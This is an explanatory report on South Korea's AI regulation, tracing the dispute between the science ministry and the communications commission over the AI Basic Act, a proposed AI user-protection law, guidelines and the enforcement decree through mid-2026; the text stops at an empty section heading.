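# South Korea's Science Ministry, Its Communications Commission and the Dispute over Protecting Users of Generative AI

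## Two regulators and two plans for an AI law, to May 2024

Two South Korean government bodies disagree about how the law should protect people who use generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) sponsored a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Korea Communications Commission (KCC), which regulated broadcasting and protected telecom and internet users, announced in March 2024 that it wanted a separate law for users of AI services. It kept that plan after the general law passed. The KMCC replaced the commission in October 2025. Korea now has one AI law in force and a plan for a second. The dispute is over whether the second law would fill a gap or only add what Koreans call overlapping regulation, meaning similar duties on the same company for the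 same conduct, under two laws or two agencies.

### Two heirs of one ministry

Both bodies grew out of the Ministry of Information and Communication, which ran telecoms policy until a new government dissolved it in 2008. Much of its authority over telecoms went to the newly created KCC, which also absorbed the old broadcasting regulator. In 2013 another new government moved responsibility for telecoms policy and for regulating carriers to a science ministry, which took the name MSIT in 2017. The KCC kept much of its authority over broadcasting and remained responsible for protecting telecom and internet users.

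Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that this descent explains a good deal about Korean AI policy. The MSIT has one vice minister's office for science policy and another that carries on the work of the old communications ministry, and AI went to the second. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, compares this to putting the US Federal Communications Commission in charge of AI. He has a stake in the debate, since he advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the European Union's AI law and has a role in the presidential AI council that has since called for changes to the Korean law. But his point about the vice ministers is based on the decree that sets out the ministry's structure, so it holds even if his wider argument is wrong.

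The MSIT promotes an industry as well as regulating it. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces 2024 Work Plan* (2024) reports that the ministry planned to spend about 770 billion won on AI in everyday life. In the same plan, the ministry promised cheaper 5G contracts and the repeal of the Device Distribution Act, a law on how mobile phones reach customers. The KCC promised to repeal the same act in its own 2024 work plan. According to an overview by the law firm White & Case on JD Supra, the MSIT sets overall AI policy and direction, while the KCC regulates AI in communications and media, including services that recommend content. Under this division, a chatbot that millions of people use could fall under either body.

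### How telecom law reached online platforms

The KCC's claim to authority over AI services rests on the "value-added telecommunications service", a category in the Telecommunications Business Act, the main statute on telecoms companies. The category began with "value-added networks", in which a firm resold a carrier's circuits together with an extra service of its own. Park points out that this had nothing to do with websites or servers. Officials of the old communications ministry and its successors reinterpreted the category to include internet companies and then digital platforms. American regulators, by contrast, deregulated the equivalent class of service in 1980, and US law continued to distinguish telecoms from information services. Korean law does not make this distinction, so the government could treat a search engine or a messaging app as a kind of telecoms business.

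This affected companies well outside the telephone business. In 2021 the Assembly amended the Telecommunications Business Act to regulate how Apple and Google handle payments inside apps. Park likens the measure to the rules that make a telephone company sell its services separately. Lee reported in *Bamituui publishes first telecommunications law interpretation guide for AI service providers* that a guide the KMCC published in January 2026 also treats AI providers as value-added telecommunications providers. Under that interpretation, the commission did not need a new statute to have some authority over chatbots.

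The KCC could already investigate and fine companies under the Telecommunications Business Act, which prohibits, among other things, harming users' interests and failing to tell them important things about a service. Chambers' *Recent Developments in South Korean TMT Regulations* (2025), a survey by the law firm Lee & Ko, describes a case from February 2024 in which the KCC imposed about 450 million won (some 310,000 dollars) in penalties and fines on Twitch, the American video-streaming service. The KCC penalised Twitch for limiting picture quality without good reason, unilaterally ending its recorded-video service and lacking adequate technical measures against illegal content. The law allowed a penalty of up to 3 per cent of the relevant revenue for forced in-app payments, and the KCC wanted to double that.

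The commission also had two milder tools. Each year it published grades for telecoms carriers and large online services on how well they looked after their users, and a committee attached to it mediated disputes between users and companies.

A second statute, the Network Act, covers information and communications networks, with rules against spreading illegal and harmful material online and rules to protect children and adolescents. It applies less clearly to generative AI than the prohibited acts do, because several of its duties depend on the meaning of "distribution". A person who posts a fake video on a social network distributes it, but it is harder to say whether a chatbot distributes the answer it gives to one user. Lee reports that the researchers behind the 2026 guide thought this might depend on how people use the service. This uncertainty was the commission's best legal argument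 for a new law, though it concerns only part of the existing rules.

The two bodies had already disagreed over how to regulate online platforms. In May 2023 the KCC announced a plan for a Platform User Protection Act, which would target illegal content and invasions of privacy. Chambers compares it to the EU's Digital Services Act. The MSIT preferred self-regulation for the same companies, with targeted rules where it saw a need. When the KCC proposed a user-protection law for AI ten months later, it was extending an approach it had already proposed for search engines and social networks.

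### How an agency gets a law passed

Article 52 of the Korean constitution allows both the executive and members of the National Assembly to propose bills. An agency that wants a new statute can draft a government bill or find a member willing to introduce the text. The first route takes longer because the government must give public notice of the bill and assess the effects of any new regulation. Park writes that agencies often use the second route to avoid these steps, and he cites OECD figures showing that the executive initiates only 6 per cent of Korean primary laws. An agency that hands a bill to a member can still influence it, because agency officials continue to negotiate the text until the final vote.

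The KCC worked this way too. Asia Business Daily's *Nakao AI Content to Get 'Tags'* describes how, later in 2024, the commission pursued compulsory labels for AI-made content through an amendment to the Network Act that Kim Jang-gyeom of the conservative People Power Party had introduced. The shortcut has a drawback when two agencies want laws on related subjects. A member's bill can reach a committee without the public notice and impact assessment that let a company or another ministry object that a new duty repeats an old one.

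Whichever route a bill takes, a standing committee examines it first, usually through a subcommittee. If the committee approves the bill, it goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee and then to a vote of the whole Assembly. The MSIT and the KCC answer to the same standing committee, the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee. The same members therefore see both agencies' plans, which could help, but Park doubts that they have much attention to spare. Control of the public broadcasters is one of the most bitter subjects in Korean politics, and the parties tend to send the committee people who can fight over it. In the Assembly that convened at the end of May 2024, eleven of the committee's twenty members were former journalists and three had a background in science or technology.

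### The merged bill of February 2023

The MSIT's plan was the older of the two. A government-wide AI strategy of December 2019 called for a basic legal framework for AI, and the ministry assigned the drafting to one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency. It also convened a task force, mostly of practising lawyers and academics, four times between 2020 and 2023. Members of the Assembly introduced the bills, and Park counts eleven during the 21st Assembly (2020 to 2024). On 14 February 2023 a subcommittee of the science and communications committee approved a single text merging seven of them.

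The bill passed the subcommittee but went no further. It still had to pass the full committee, the judiciary committee and a plenary vote, so White & Case's overview is wrong to say that the National Assembly passed it.

The text had a double title, roughly the Act on Promotion of the AI Industry and Framework for Establishing Trustworthy AI, and its contents matched. For industry there was support for innovative companies, a national AI plan and an AI committee under the prime minister. There was also a principle of "allow first, regulate later", under which companies could bring new AI technology to market and the state would restrict it afterwards if it had cause. For everyone else there was a legal basis for a set of AI ethics principles, and a class of "high-risk AI" subject to extra duties. According to JD Supra the class covered AI in:

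- energy, nuclear facilities and transport
- healthcare and medical devices
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- judgements with a serious effect on a person's rights, such as hiring or loan decisions
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public

A mid-2024 overview in the legal directory Legal 500 describes what most of the Korean AI bills of the period would have required of companies in this class. A company would have to check whether its product counted as high-risk, and could ask the MSIT to confirm. If the product was high-risk, the company would have to tell users so in advance, manage the risks, keep documents and explain what data it had used for training. The list of high-risk uses did not include ordinary chatbots for homework or conversation. Drafters were discussing a separate duty to notify people when a product used generative AI, but the bills focused on sensitive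 uses such as loan applications, which are not what most people use AI for.

Park argues that the ministry combined promotion and regulation in one statute because it wanted a law quickly and needed votes from people who wanted different things. He writes that ministry officials have implied in private that they mainly wanted a legal basis for industrial policy and accepted the regulatory parts to win support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers. He also infers that the ministry chose a law covering every sector to expand its own authority while other agencies competed for control of AI policy. He qualifies this inference by noting that Korean governments face harsh criticism after any accident for which no law exists, which is sufficient reason to hurry.

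On 9 March 2023, three weeks after the subcommittee vote, the Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice and other groups held an emergency press conference against the bill. They said it was "focused solely on promoting the AI industry" and asked the committee to re-examine all of it. "Solely" was unfair, because the bill also had a high-risk class and a duty to inform users. Their objection to "allow first, regulate later" was harder to answer. Writing that principle into the country's basic AI law would put the burden on whoever wanted to restrict a product, and by then people might already have been harmed. The groups that led the campaign over the following years, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted a law closer to the EU's, which would ban some uses of AI. The Korean bill classed some uses as high-risk but banned none.

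In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, took much the same position. It recommended that the Assembly delete the principle and add an assessment of AI's effects on human rights. The bill made no progress, and in May 2024 the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, warned that the opportunity would pass if the Assembly did not act that month. The Assembly did not act, and the bill lapsed when the 21st Assembly's term ended on 29 May. Any successor would have to be introduced as a new bill.

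### The commission's announcement of March 2024

On 21 March 2024, while the ministry's bill was stalled, KCC chairman Kim Hong-il presented the commission's plan for the year. Asia Business Daily's *KCC Announces "Comprehensive Measures to Eradicate Fake Information"* (2024) summarises the plan, which included a new law provisionally named the Act on the Protection of Users of Artificial Intelligence Services (인공지능서비스 이용자 보호법). The plan also included a single media law for broadcasters and streaming services, new public duties for the web portals Naver and Daum, and a campaign against false information. As the headline suggests, the press was more interested in that campaign than in the AI law.

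Alongside the AI law, the commission announced two measures. Anyone posting AI-generated content would have to label it, and people harmed by AI would have a dedicated place to report it and seek relief. Legal 500 describes the law itself somewhat differently, with an internal system for reporting to the government on user protection and a basic impact assessment of AI services on release. Because this system would take reports for the government rather than complaints from the public, it may be a separate part of the plan or another version of the same part. Without a published text, nobody outside the commission could tell which.

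The impact assessment is the more consequential item. The ministry's bill reserved its heavier duties for listed areas such as medicine, hiring and transport. Legal 500 mentions no such limit in the commission's plan, and if there was none, an ordinary chatbot would have needed an assessment that the ministry's bill did not require. The maker of a hospital's diagnostic system could have faced both the ministry's risk-management duties and the commission's assessment.

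Labels raised a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. Drafters of the general law were discussing a notice to tell users that a product uses generative AI. A label on a posted picture has a different purpose, because it informs people who may never have used the product. A company that ran both an image generator and a social network would have had to build systems for both duties, and possibly answer to two agencies.

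A third option was to amend the Network Act. JD Supra describes proposed amendments that would have brought providers of AI-based information under that law and required companies to notify the KCC when they offered AI-based recommendations. Such changes could have given the commission part of what it wanted without a new statute, but it still asked for one. In mid-2024, Legal 500 reported that the details of the bill were still undisclosed, so companies could not tell how thorough a "basic" assessment would be, who would read it, or what would happen to a service that did badly.

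## How the AI Basic Act was passed and what it gave the ministry, June 2024 to January 2025

By late November 2024, members of the new 22nd National Assembly had introduced 19 bills for a general AI law. Five came from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both sides jointly, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim on the law's passage. With support from both sides, some kind of AI law was likely to pass, but it was less clear how much protection for users would remain after the committee merged the bills.

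### What the bills offered users

On 31 October 2024, Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and two digital-rights groups published *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* ("civil society opinion on the AI bills") (2024), a comparison of the eleven bills then pending. Most of the bills listed the same high-risk areas in nearly the same words, and all eleven assumed that the MSIT would be the responsible ministry. Only Kwon Chil-seung's bill banned any uses of AI, and it left the choice of uses to a presidential decree. Lee Hoon-ki's bill included an impact assessment but required companies only to make an effort to carry one out.

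Unlike the other bills, Hwang Hee's would have let users of high-risk AI demand an explanation, object to a service or refuse it, and ask for the relevant documents. It would also have created a committee to mediate disputes over AI. When the bills were merged, the committee was dropped, and the right to an explanation became mainly a requirement that companies draw up a plan for providing one.

The civic groups wanted an independent authority to enforce the law and hear complaints. They thought the MSIT had concentrated on promoting the industry and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights. They also complained that most bills set no penalty for neglecting the high-risk duties. The ministry replied that penalties needed a social consensus, and the groups asked whether the other provisions needed one too. The groups were the ministry's most persistent critics, but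 they did not propose the KCC as the authority, so they were not campaigning for the commission's law either.

In January 2025 the KCC still had no bill and was listing the user-protection law among those it intended to write. It was poorly placed to promote one because it was short of members and the Assembly had impeached its chair, Lee Jin-sook, in August 2024, days after she took office. This may have slowed the work, but that is conjecture, and the commission had not published a text before the impeachment either.

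The two agencies did not openly confront each other over AI, and their rivalry shows more in their proposals than in what their officials said about each other. On 28 June 2024, according to Chambers, the MSIT proposed amending the Telecommunications Business Act to give a legal basis to self-regulation by value-added telecommunications providers. The KCC still wanted its own user-protection rules for the same companies.

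### From committee to plenary vote

On 26 November the science and communications committee unanimously approved a single text combining the 19 bills, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The new text replaced the earlier term "high-risk" with "high-impact AI", a term that Park traces to a Canadian bill. It also left out the principle of "allow first, regulate later", which civic groups had argued against since March 2023. Park says that the 22nd Assembly removed the principle during review, while the civic groups wrote that the previous Assembly had already removed it and that two of the new bills had brought it back.

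On 3 December the My Daily reporter Park Seong-gyu (박성규) wrote that the judiciary committee would probably vote on the AI bill on 9 December and the full Assembly on the 10th. Companies told him that "high-impact" was too vague, that watermarks had technical limits and that the law might lead to overlapping regulation. That night President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. On 11 December the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, was still urging members to pass the bill quickly for the country's sake. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. The bill was delayed by only about two weeks.

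The judiciary committee took up the bill on 17 December. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that members agreed on speed but not on much of the content. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party attacked the exemption for defence and national security, whose limits the bill left to a presidential decree. He pointed out that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the martial-law crisis, and asked whether the exemption could cover AI used in that way. Yoo replied that the bill was a basic law and that matters needing specific rules should get separate laws later. According to the minutes that Park cites, the committee's chairman wanted to pass the bill first and fix it by amendment, which he compared to setting off "with the passenger doors open".

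Yoo was talking about defence, but his argument also counts against opposing a second AI law on principle. If the general law was only a base for more specific ones, a law for users of AI services could be one of them. He did not call for such a law, and the reported exchanges do not mention the KCC's plan.

The Ministry of Culture did object in the meeting. Its copyright director, Jeong Hyang-mi, wanted the transparency article to require companies to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called this unacceptable. She said the addition was unnecessary because other laws with special provisions already took precedence over the bill. Yoo said that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and acting president, had settled the question that morning, and that Jeong had ignored the proper hierarchy.

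Kim Hyun was referring to Article 5, on the Act's relationship to other statutes. Her description matters for the KCC because, if other laws' special provisions take priority, the Act does not stop the Assembly from passing a separate law for AI users, and that law's rules could prevail where they differ from the Act's. But a clause that decides which rule takes priority may not spare a company from doing similar work twice when it can comply with both laws, for example by writing two similar assessments for two agencies.

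The judiciary committee approved the bill that day, and the plenary session passed it on 26 December.

### What companies owe users

The Act's main protections for users are in Article 31, on transparency, and Articles 33 to 35, on high-impact AI. The MSIT enforces all of them.

| Article | What a company must do | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
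| 31(2) and (3) | Mark generative AI output as such, and make this clear to users when sound, images or video could pass for real | The MSIT can investigate and order a correction; ignoring the order brings a fine |
| 33 | Check beforehand whether its AI is high-impact, asking the MSIT to confirm if necessary | No fine attached |
| 34 | For high-impact AI: manage risks, plan explanations and user protection, provide human oversight, keep documents | The MSIT can investigate and order a correction; ignoring the order brings a fine |
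| 35 | For high-impact AI: make an effort to assess effects on basic rights beforehand | No fine attached; state bodies give preference to assessed products |

The act treats AI as high-impact if it is likely to seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in one of ten listed areas, which include drinking water and the evaluation of school pupils. The list closely resembles the one in the 2023 bill, and the government can add areas by decree. It does not cover a general chatbot that helps an adult write letters. The adult is entitled to know that the service uses AI and that AI produced the text, but the "user protection plan" in Article 34 applies only to high-impact systems.

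The KCC's March 2024 plan had gone further, with a basic impact assessment when an AI service was released. Article 35 is narrower, and it is also weaker because a company only has to "endeavor" to make the assessment. Companies that want to sell to the government have some commercial incentive to do it, since an assessed product has a better chance of being chosen, but that incentive doesn't apply to a service whose customers are all private individuals.

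The labelling rules also leave a gap, because they bind only companies that provide AI. Park points out that end users make most deepfakes, and the Act does not cover them. A company may have to label a fake video that its generator produces, but the person who then posts it has no duty under the Act. The KCC's plan to make that person label it would have added a duty the Act lacks, with or without a new statute. Park also considers the second and third paragraphs of Article 31 largely redundant and attributes this to a drafting error.

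The Act's definition of users as those who receive AI products or services also drew criticism. In October the civic groups had given the example of a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients. The hospital might be the user because it receives the product, while the patient, who has most to lose from a wrong diagnosis, might have no status under the rules for users. Park makes the same criticism of the final text, in which only the impact assessment is meant to protect everyone a system affects. The problem is smaller for a chatbot, because the person typing is usually also the person at risk.

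### Complaints without compensation

The MSIT can investigate under Article 40 when it finds or suspects a breach, or when somebody reports one. Its officials can then visit a company, demand data and examine business records, according to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. An individual's complaint may therefore have consequences for the company, but these powers do not allow the ministry to award the individual anything.

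No article heading in the Act's official English translation (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) mentions users' complaints, mediation or compensation. A large foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea to submit safety results, handle requests to confirm high-impact status and support the company's safety measures, but these tasks do not include answering users. Anyone who wants money back from an AI company has to rely on other laws. The KCC already had a mediation committee and had promised a place to seek relief, so redress for users was the largest thing missing from the Act that the commission could offer.

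The fines are small too. The maximum is 30 million won, about 21,000 dollars; the KCC had fined Twitch about fifteen times as much in February 2024. Shin & Kim list only three breaches that lead to a fine: failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint the representative and disobeying an order from the ministry. A company that fails to label its output therefore faces no fine at first.

### Why the ministry wanted a general law

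Park argues that the ministry chose a general law to gain authority over AI ahead of rival agencies. In effect, he accuses it of rent-seeking, meaning that officials use rules to gain advantages for their own agency. He sees the Act as the latest step in an expansion that began with the postal service.

Park advised the ministry against the EU's approach in 2021. He argued that a single set of duties for every use would fit badly, because it could apply fairness standards to systems that pose physical dangers, or safety requirements to systems that affect people's rights. The ministry chose a general law anyway, and Park treats this as a sign that it put its authority first. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since the ministry may simply have disagreed with him. He also contributed to the changes to the Act that the presidential AI council later demanded. He belongs to the council's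 Global Cooperation Division, and a subcommittee he chaired drafted the prototype. He is not arguing for the commission, since he warned in *Why Korea’s AI Framework Act Requires Amendment Before Implementation* that a KCC law could create a fourth layer of AI regulation.

The Act offers some support for his explanation. In the judiciary committee, Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected that the power to investigate companies was not in the original text and appeared only in the merged one. An agency seeking authority would want that power, but it would also want penalties that companies feared, and the Act has hardly any. The explanation also allows for public-interest motives and fear of blame after an accident, and that mix of motives fits the text better than rent-seeking alone.

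The ministry gave its reasons on the day of the vote in a press release, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024), roughly "a new opening for the age of AI". It said that other countries were already writing rules, citing the American executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act of 2024. Yoo said that the Korean law would remove uncertainty for companies, encourage large public and private investment and help to make Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. The vote removed only some of that uncertainty. Companies now knew that there would be a law, but Shin & Kim noted that the scope of high-impact AI and the standards for meeting the duties would depend on an enforcement decree that the government had yet to write.

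The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, leaving a year to prepare before it took effect. The KCC had published its plan for the year on 14 January, and Shin & Kim's *『2025년 방송통신위원회 업무계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025) reports that the plan still included an AI user protection law.

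## The commission keeps its plan, 2025 to January 2026

The KCC's work plan of 14 January 2025 came nineteen days after the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Shin & Kim's *KCC Announces its 2025 Action Plan* (2025) lists four items on AI: a comprehensive plan for protecting AI users, guidelines for generative AI, a portal where users could report risks, and the AI user protection bill. The bill would set different duties for different types and uses of AI. It would also let the KCC evaluate how well companies protected their users, and would create a system for mediating disputes. The KCC already evaluated telecoms carriers and large online services in this way and mediated disputes involving them.

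Chambers lists two more provisions, compulsory labels for AI-generated content and a right to request an explanation. Neither is in Shin & Kim's summary of the January plan, so they may belong to a different draft.

The commission was still short of members, with only its acting chairman, Kim Tae-gyu, in office. He admitted that the vacancies made it harder to carry out policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *KCC's Follow-up Measures After Abolishing the Mobile Device Distribution Act* (2025). The AI law was not among the commission's top priorities. *2025 주요 현안 해법회의 (사회II분야)* (2025), an interior ministry (행정안전부) release on a joint briefing for the acting president that day, lists the KCC's three main tasks as blocking illegal material faster, closing gaps in platform regulation, and making handsets cheaper.

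The KCC had also renewed its plan for a separate platform law, now called the Online Service User Protection Act. Both of the commission's new laws might have covered a chatbot built into a search engine, so the KCC itself was responsible for some of the possible overlap.

In February an official at the commission presented the planned AI law as a complement to the AI Basic Act. Choonsik Yoo (2025) of MLex reports in *South Korea's planned AI user protection law to contain preventive measures* that the law would mainly list steps companies must take in advance to keep their customers from harm. It would also set out relief for people who suffered damage.

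### What the plan would have added

| | AI Basic Act | KCC's plan | Duplicates or adds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output | Compulsory labels on AI-generated content | Duplicates, unless the duty also binds people who post the content |
| Explanation | Companies must plan how to explain the results of high-impact AI | Users could request an explanation | Adds a right for users; duplicates some of the work for high-impact AI |
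| Risk tiers | Separate duties for high-impact AI, generative AI and very large models | Duties that vary by type and use of AI | Duplicates the method; the KCC's types were still unknown |
| Remedies | The MSIT can order a company to correct a breach | Mediation, relief for damage, a reporting portal | Adds mediation and relief; the portal overlaps with reports to the MSIT |
| Enforcing agency | MSIT | KCC, by implication | Adds a second regulator |

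The plan added most on remedies and least on labelling. The effect of its preventive measures is harder to judge because it would have depended on the company. The Act already required a company with a high-impact system to manage its risks and write a user protection plan, so a second list of precautions might have added little but paperwork. The maker of an ordinary chatbot had no such duties under the Act, so the same list would have been new to it.

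### The argument over a second law

The AI Basic Act requires notices and labels for users and imposes a set of duties for high-impact AI, but it gives no route to compensation to someone who loses money by relying on a chatbot. The KCC official's modest claim is therefore right about remedies. Supporters of a second law could go further and say that the Act promotes an industry and leaves harm to users uncovered, but that would be wrong given the protections it does contain. The law firm Shin & Kim comes close to this broader claim when it contrasts an Act focused on the industry's growth with a commission that puts managing risks first.

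The KCC made a more specific case in the generative AI guidelines it issued that February. If AI-generated text defames somebody, it may be impossible to identify a person who did it. The developer and the company offering the service are also hard to hold responsible, because they usually had no malicious intent, so existing procedures may not help the victim. This problem is real, but mediation alone would not solve it, because a mediator can save the victim a lawsuit but still needs some rule about who should pay.

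In the abstract of his article on amending the Act, Park warned that a KCC law would create a fourfold system of regulation alongside the AI Basic Act, the Personal Information Protection Act and the Credit Information Act. Chambers explains that the privacy law lets people object to, and ask for an explanation of, automated decisions that significantly affect their rights. The credit law gives similar rights over automated credit evaluation.

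Park's warning best fits a bank that uses AI to screen loans. Loan screening is on the Act's list of high-impact uses, and both of the older laws can apply to it. If the KCC then created its own right to an explanation, the bank might have to prepare much the same explanation under four laws. However, three of those requirements would exist without the KCC, and it was unclear whether the commission's law would cover a bank's loan model at all. A chatbot that helps with homework does not evaluate credit or make the kind of decisions covered by the privacy law's rule, so the KCC's law would be only the second AI law to apply to it. The Telecommunications Business Act, which Park left out of his count, might also apply.

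Park's alternative allows the commission a larger role than his warning suggests. He wanted the lead ministry to write one framework for AI that affects people's rights and another for AI that affects their safety. Each agency would then adapt its own laws. In his later article, Park points out that the EU protects ChatGPT subscribers through its laws on online services, and he argues for keeping the rules for AI systems separate from the rules for services that use them. The KCC was proposing something like that division, but Park disliked its method. He thinks Korea should first adjust its existing consumer laws, and that both the MSIT and the commission have applied telecom law too broadly to the internet.

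The presidential AI council took up the complaint about overlap in December 2025, when it released a draft of its AI Action Plan. The council warned that ministries were pursuing AI bills "in a fragmented manner" and that companies could face conflicting or duplicate rules. Park helped shape that part of the plan, so it isn't independent support for his view, but it does show that the president's advisers had adopted his objection.

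### Guidelines instead of a statute

The KCC could issue guidelines without the Assembly. It adopted them on 28 February 2025. They took effect on 28 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications Commission's Guidelines for the Protection of Users* (2025). The guidelines apply to companies that develop generative AI models or offer services based on them, but they are not legally binding. The commission must review them every two years.

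The guidelines begin with four principles: human dignity and oversight, explanations that users can understand, safe operation, and no discriminatory or unfair results. The KCC then set out six areas of practice:

- protecting people's reputation, privacy and other personal rights, for example by monitoring output and taking reports from users
- telling users that AI produced the output, and giving them basic information about how it reaches its results
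- reducing bias, and giving users a simple way to report it
- telling users before their prompts and results become training data, and letting them agree or refuse
- explaining which responsibilities fall on the company and which on the user
- discouraging harmful content, and keeping it from adolescents

Several of these, such as the choice about training data, go beyond the AI Basic Act because they apply to any generative AI service, whatever its use. The KCC knew that labelling was the ministry's area. An appendix reproduces the Act's labelling clause, and the guidelines let each company choose its own method.

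The appendix also describes how existing services, which it does not name, were handling these problems. Their age rules varied widely. One service admitted only verified adults aged 19 or over, while another let in children under 14 with a guardian's consent. The KCC presented such rules as examples and did not choose between them.

Shin & Kim advised companies to take the guidelines seriously because the KCC might later turn them into binding rules. Kim, the acting chairman, doubted that they could become law as they stood, and said they would play "a complementary role to legal regulation". One item is usable as advice but would be hard to enforce with fines, because it has companies review users' prompts and the resulting output against "moral and ethical standards" that the guidelines do not define. Companies would also have to read a great deal of what their users type.

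### A new commission and old telecom law

The KMCC replaced the KCC in October 2025. It inherited the KCC's responsibility for protecting telecom and internet users and took over responsibility for pay television from the MSIT. AI policy stayed with the ministry, whose minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now also had the rank of deputy prime minister.

The work on AI users continued through the change. In March 2025 the KCC had set up a research group with legal specialists and the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a policy research body, to examine how existing telecom law applied to AI. The KMCC published the result on 20 January 2026, two days before the AI Basic Act took effect. The MSIT had meanwhile assigned the same institute to write its guideline on AI impact assessments, so both agencies were getting some of their advice from it.

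Asia Business Daily's *Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Publishes User Protection Law Guide* reports that an AI service can count as both a value-added telecommunications service and an information and communications service under the Network Act. The researchers were firmest on the Telecommunications Business Act, applying its prohibitions to AI companies. They also reviewed that law's clauses on user protection and compensation, according to Lee, which matters because the AI Basic Act has no equivalent.

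The researchers were less sure about the Network Act's rules on illegal and harmful content, because the meaning of "distribution" was unsettled. More generally, it was unclear which law applied, because AI services vary and companies deliver them in different ways. They proposed improvements to prevent gaps in user protection.

If the guide is right, the KMCC can already penalise a chatbot company for misleading its customers. But a guide cannot give a regulator powers that the statute does not, and the courts had recently read the statute narrowly. The KCC had penalised Facebook for rerouting Korean users' connections in a way that made the service worse. Park notes that the Supreme Court cancelled the sanctions in December 2023 because it did not consider the rerouting the kind of harm to users that the Telecommunications Business Act prohibits. An AI company could make a similar argument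 about a bad answer from a chatbot. Park is sceptical of the guide and writes that the KMCC issued it "to allege" that telecom law broadly covers AI services.

### The ministry's enforcement decree

The MSIT spent the same year filling in the details of its own law. It released a draft decree in September 2025 and took formal comments from 12 November to 22 December. The final decree came out on 21 January 2026, the day after the KMCC's guide. The ministry issued guidelines with it, which explain to companies how the ministry reads the Act but do not bind the courts.

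Under one of those guidelines, the MSIT counts as "users" businesses that use AI in their own work, such as the hospital in the civic groups' example. In Park's example, a developer makes a hiring system and a startup resells it to an employer. The developer and the startup have duties under the Act, and the employer is the user they must protect. The job applicant, whom the system may reject, is only an "affected person". Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) confirms that the Act does not regulate users, so the employer has no duties under it. The ministry's guidelines recommend considering affected people too, but Park finds no basis for this in the statute.

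The KCC's 2025 guidelines define "user" differently from the ministry, including anyone who shares or consumes AI-generated content. Someone who sees a deepfake on a social network is therefore a user under the commission's definition, but not under the ministry's if that person never received the AI service itself. A statute with the commission's definition would protect many people whom the Act's rules for users miss. Companies would also have to work with two meanings of "user" when they wrote their policies.

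The decree reduces some overlapping regulation. Under Article 27(5), a company that takes equivalent measures under certain other laws is treated as having met its duties for high-impact AI. Park lists digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships as covered, some for only part of the duties. His list does not include loan screening, the best example of his four layers.

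The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names some of the bodies the ministry consulted on this rule: the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, the Financial Services Commission, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, the trade ministry and the privacy regulator. These are only examples, so the ministry may also have consulted the KMCC. The rule would do little for a company subject to both AI laws, because it covers duties for high-impact AI, whereas the clearest duplication in the KCC's plan was in labelling. The decree also could not make compliance with the Act count as compliance with a KMCC law. The Assembly would have to write that into the new law.

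The decree and its guideline are fairly lenient on labelling. A logo or a line of text on the screen is enough while the user stays inside the service. Once the user downloads or shares the output, it needs either a mark people can see or hear, or a machine-readable mark plus at least one notice people can perceive. A deepfake needs a mark people can clearly recognise. Companies need not label anything where the use of AI is obvious.

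The ministry also narrowed the category of high-impact AI. Its guideline covers hiring only when it is fully automated, for instance, and officials said that few existing uses apart from highly automated cars would qualify. This makes Park's warning much weaker for now, since one of his four layers does not apply to systems outside the category. It also strengthens the commission's case, because fewer people benefit from the Act's user protection plans. In the guideline, the ministry does ask companies to try to compensate users after an incident, but only for this small group of systems.

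Some lawmakers wanted a longer delay. In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the science and communications committee, introduced a bill to postpone the Act's enforcement by three years. The National Human Rights Commission urged caution about any postponement, and the bill failed to win support in the committee. The ministry instead chose to hold back fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026 and to investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a violation of human rights. A help desk would advise companies in the meantime.

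The delay applied only to the AI Basic Act. The KMCC could still investigate and fine an AI company under the Telecommunications Business Act if the courts accepted the commission's reading of that law.

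## The user-protection law returns, 2026

On 10 June 2026 the MSIT and the KMCC set up a joint policy council. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister whose office handles AI, represented the ministry, and Ko Min-su, a standing commissioner, represented the KMCC. Ahn Se-jun of the news site iNews24 reports in *과기정통부-방미통위 정책협의체 출범* (2026) that the council would cover three fields: AI, media and streaming, and digital regulation and user protection. In the third, they agreed to build a user-protection system together because AI services were spreading and cyber intrusions were increasing.

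They were more specific about data. The KMCC would give the ministry's AI data hub some of its broadcast video, and the body that reviews broadcasts and online content would give monitoring data to the teams building Korean AI models for the ministry. Ahn reports no division of work on user protection and no decision on a second law. Ryu Je-myung said the two bodies should cooperate "like the two wheels of a cart". Three months later, the KMCC alone presented its plan for a law.

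### The speech and the programme of September

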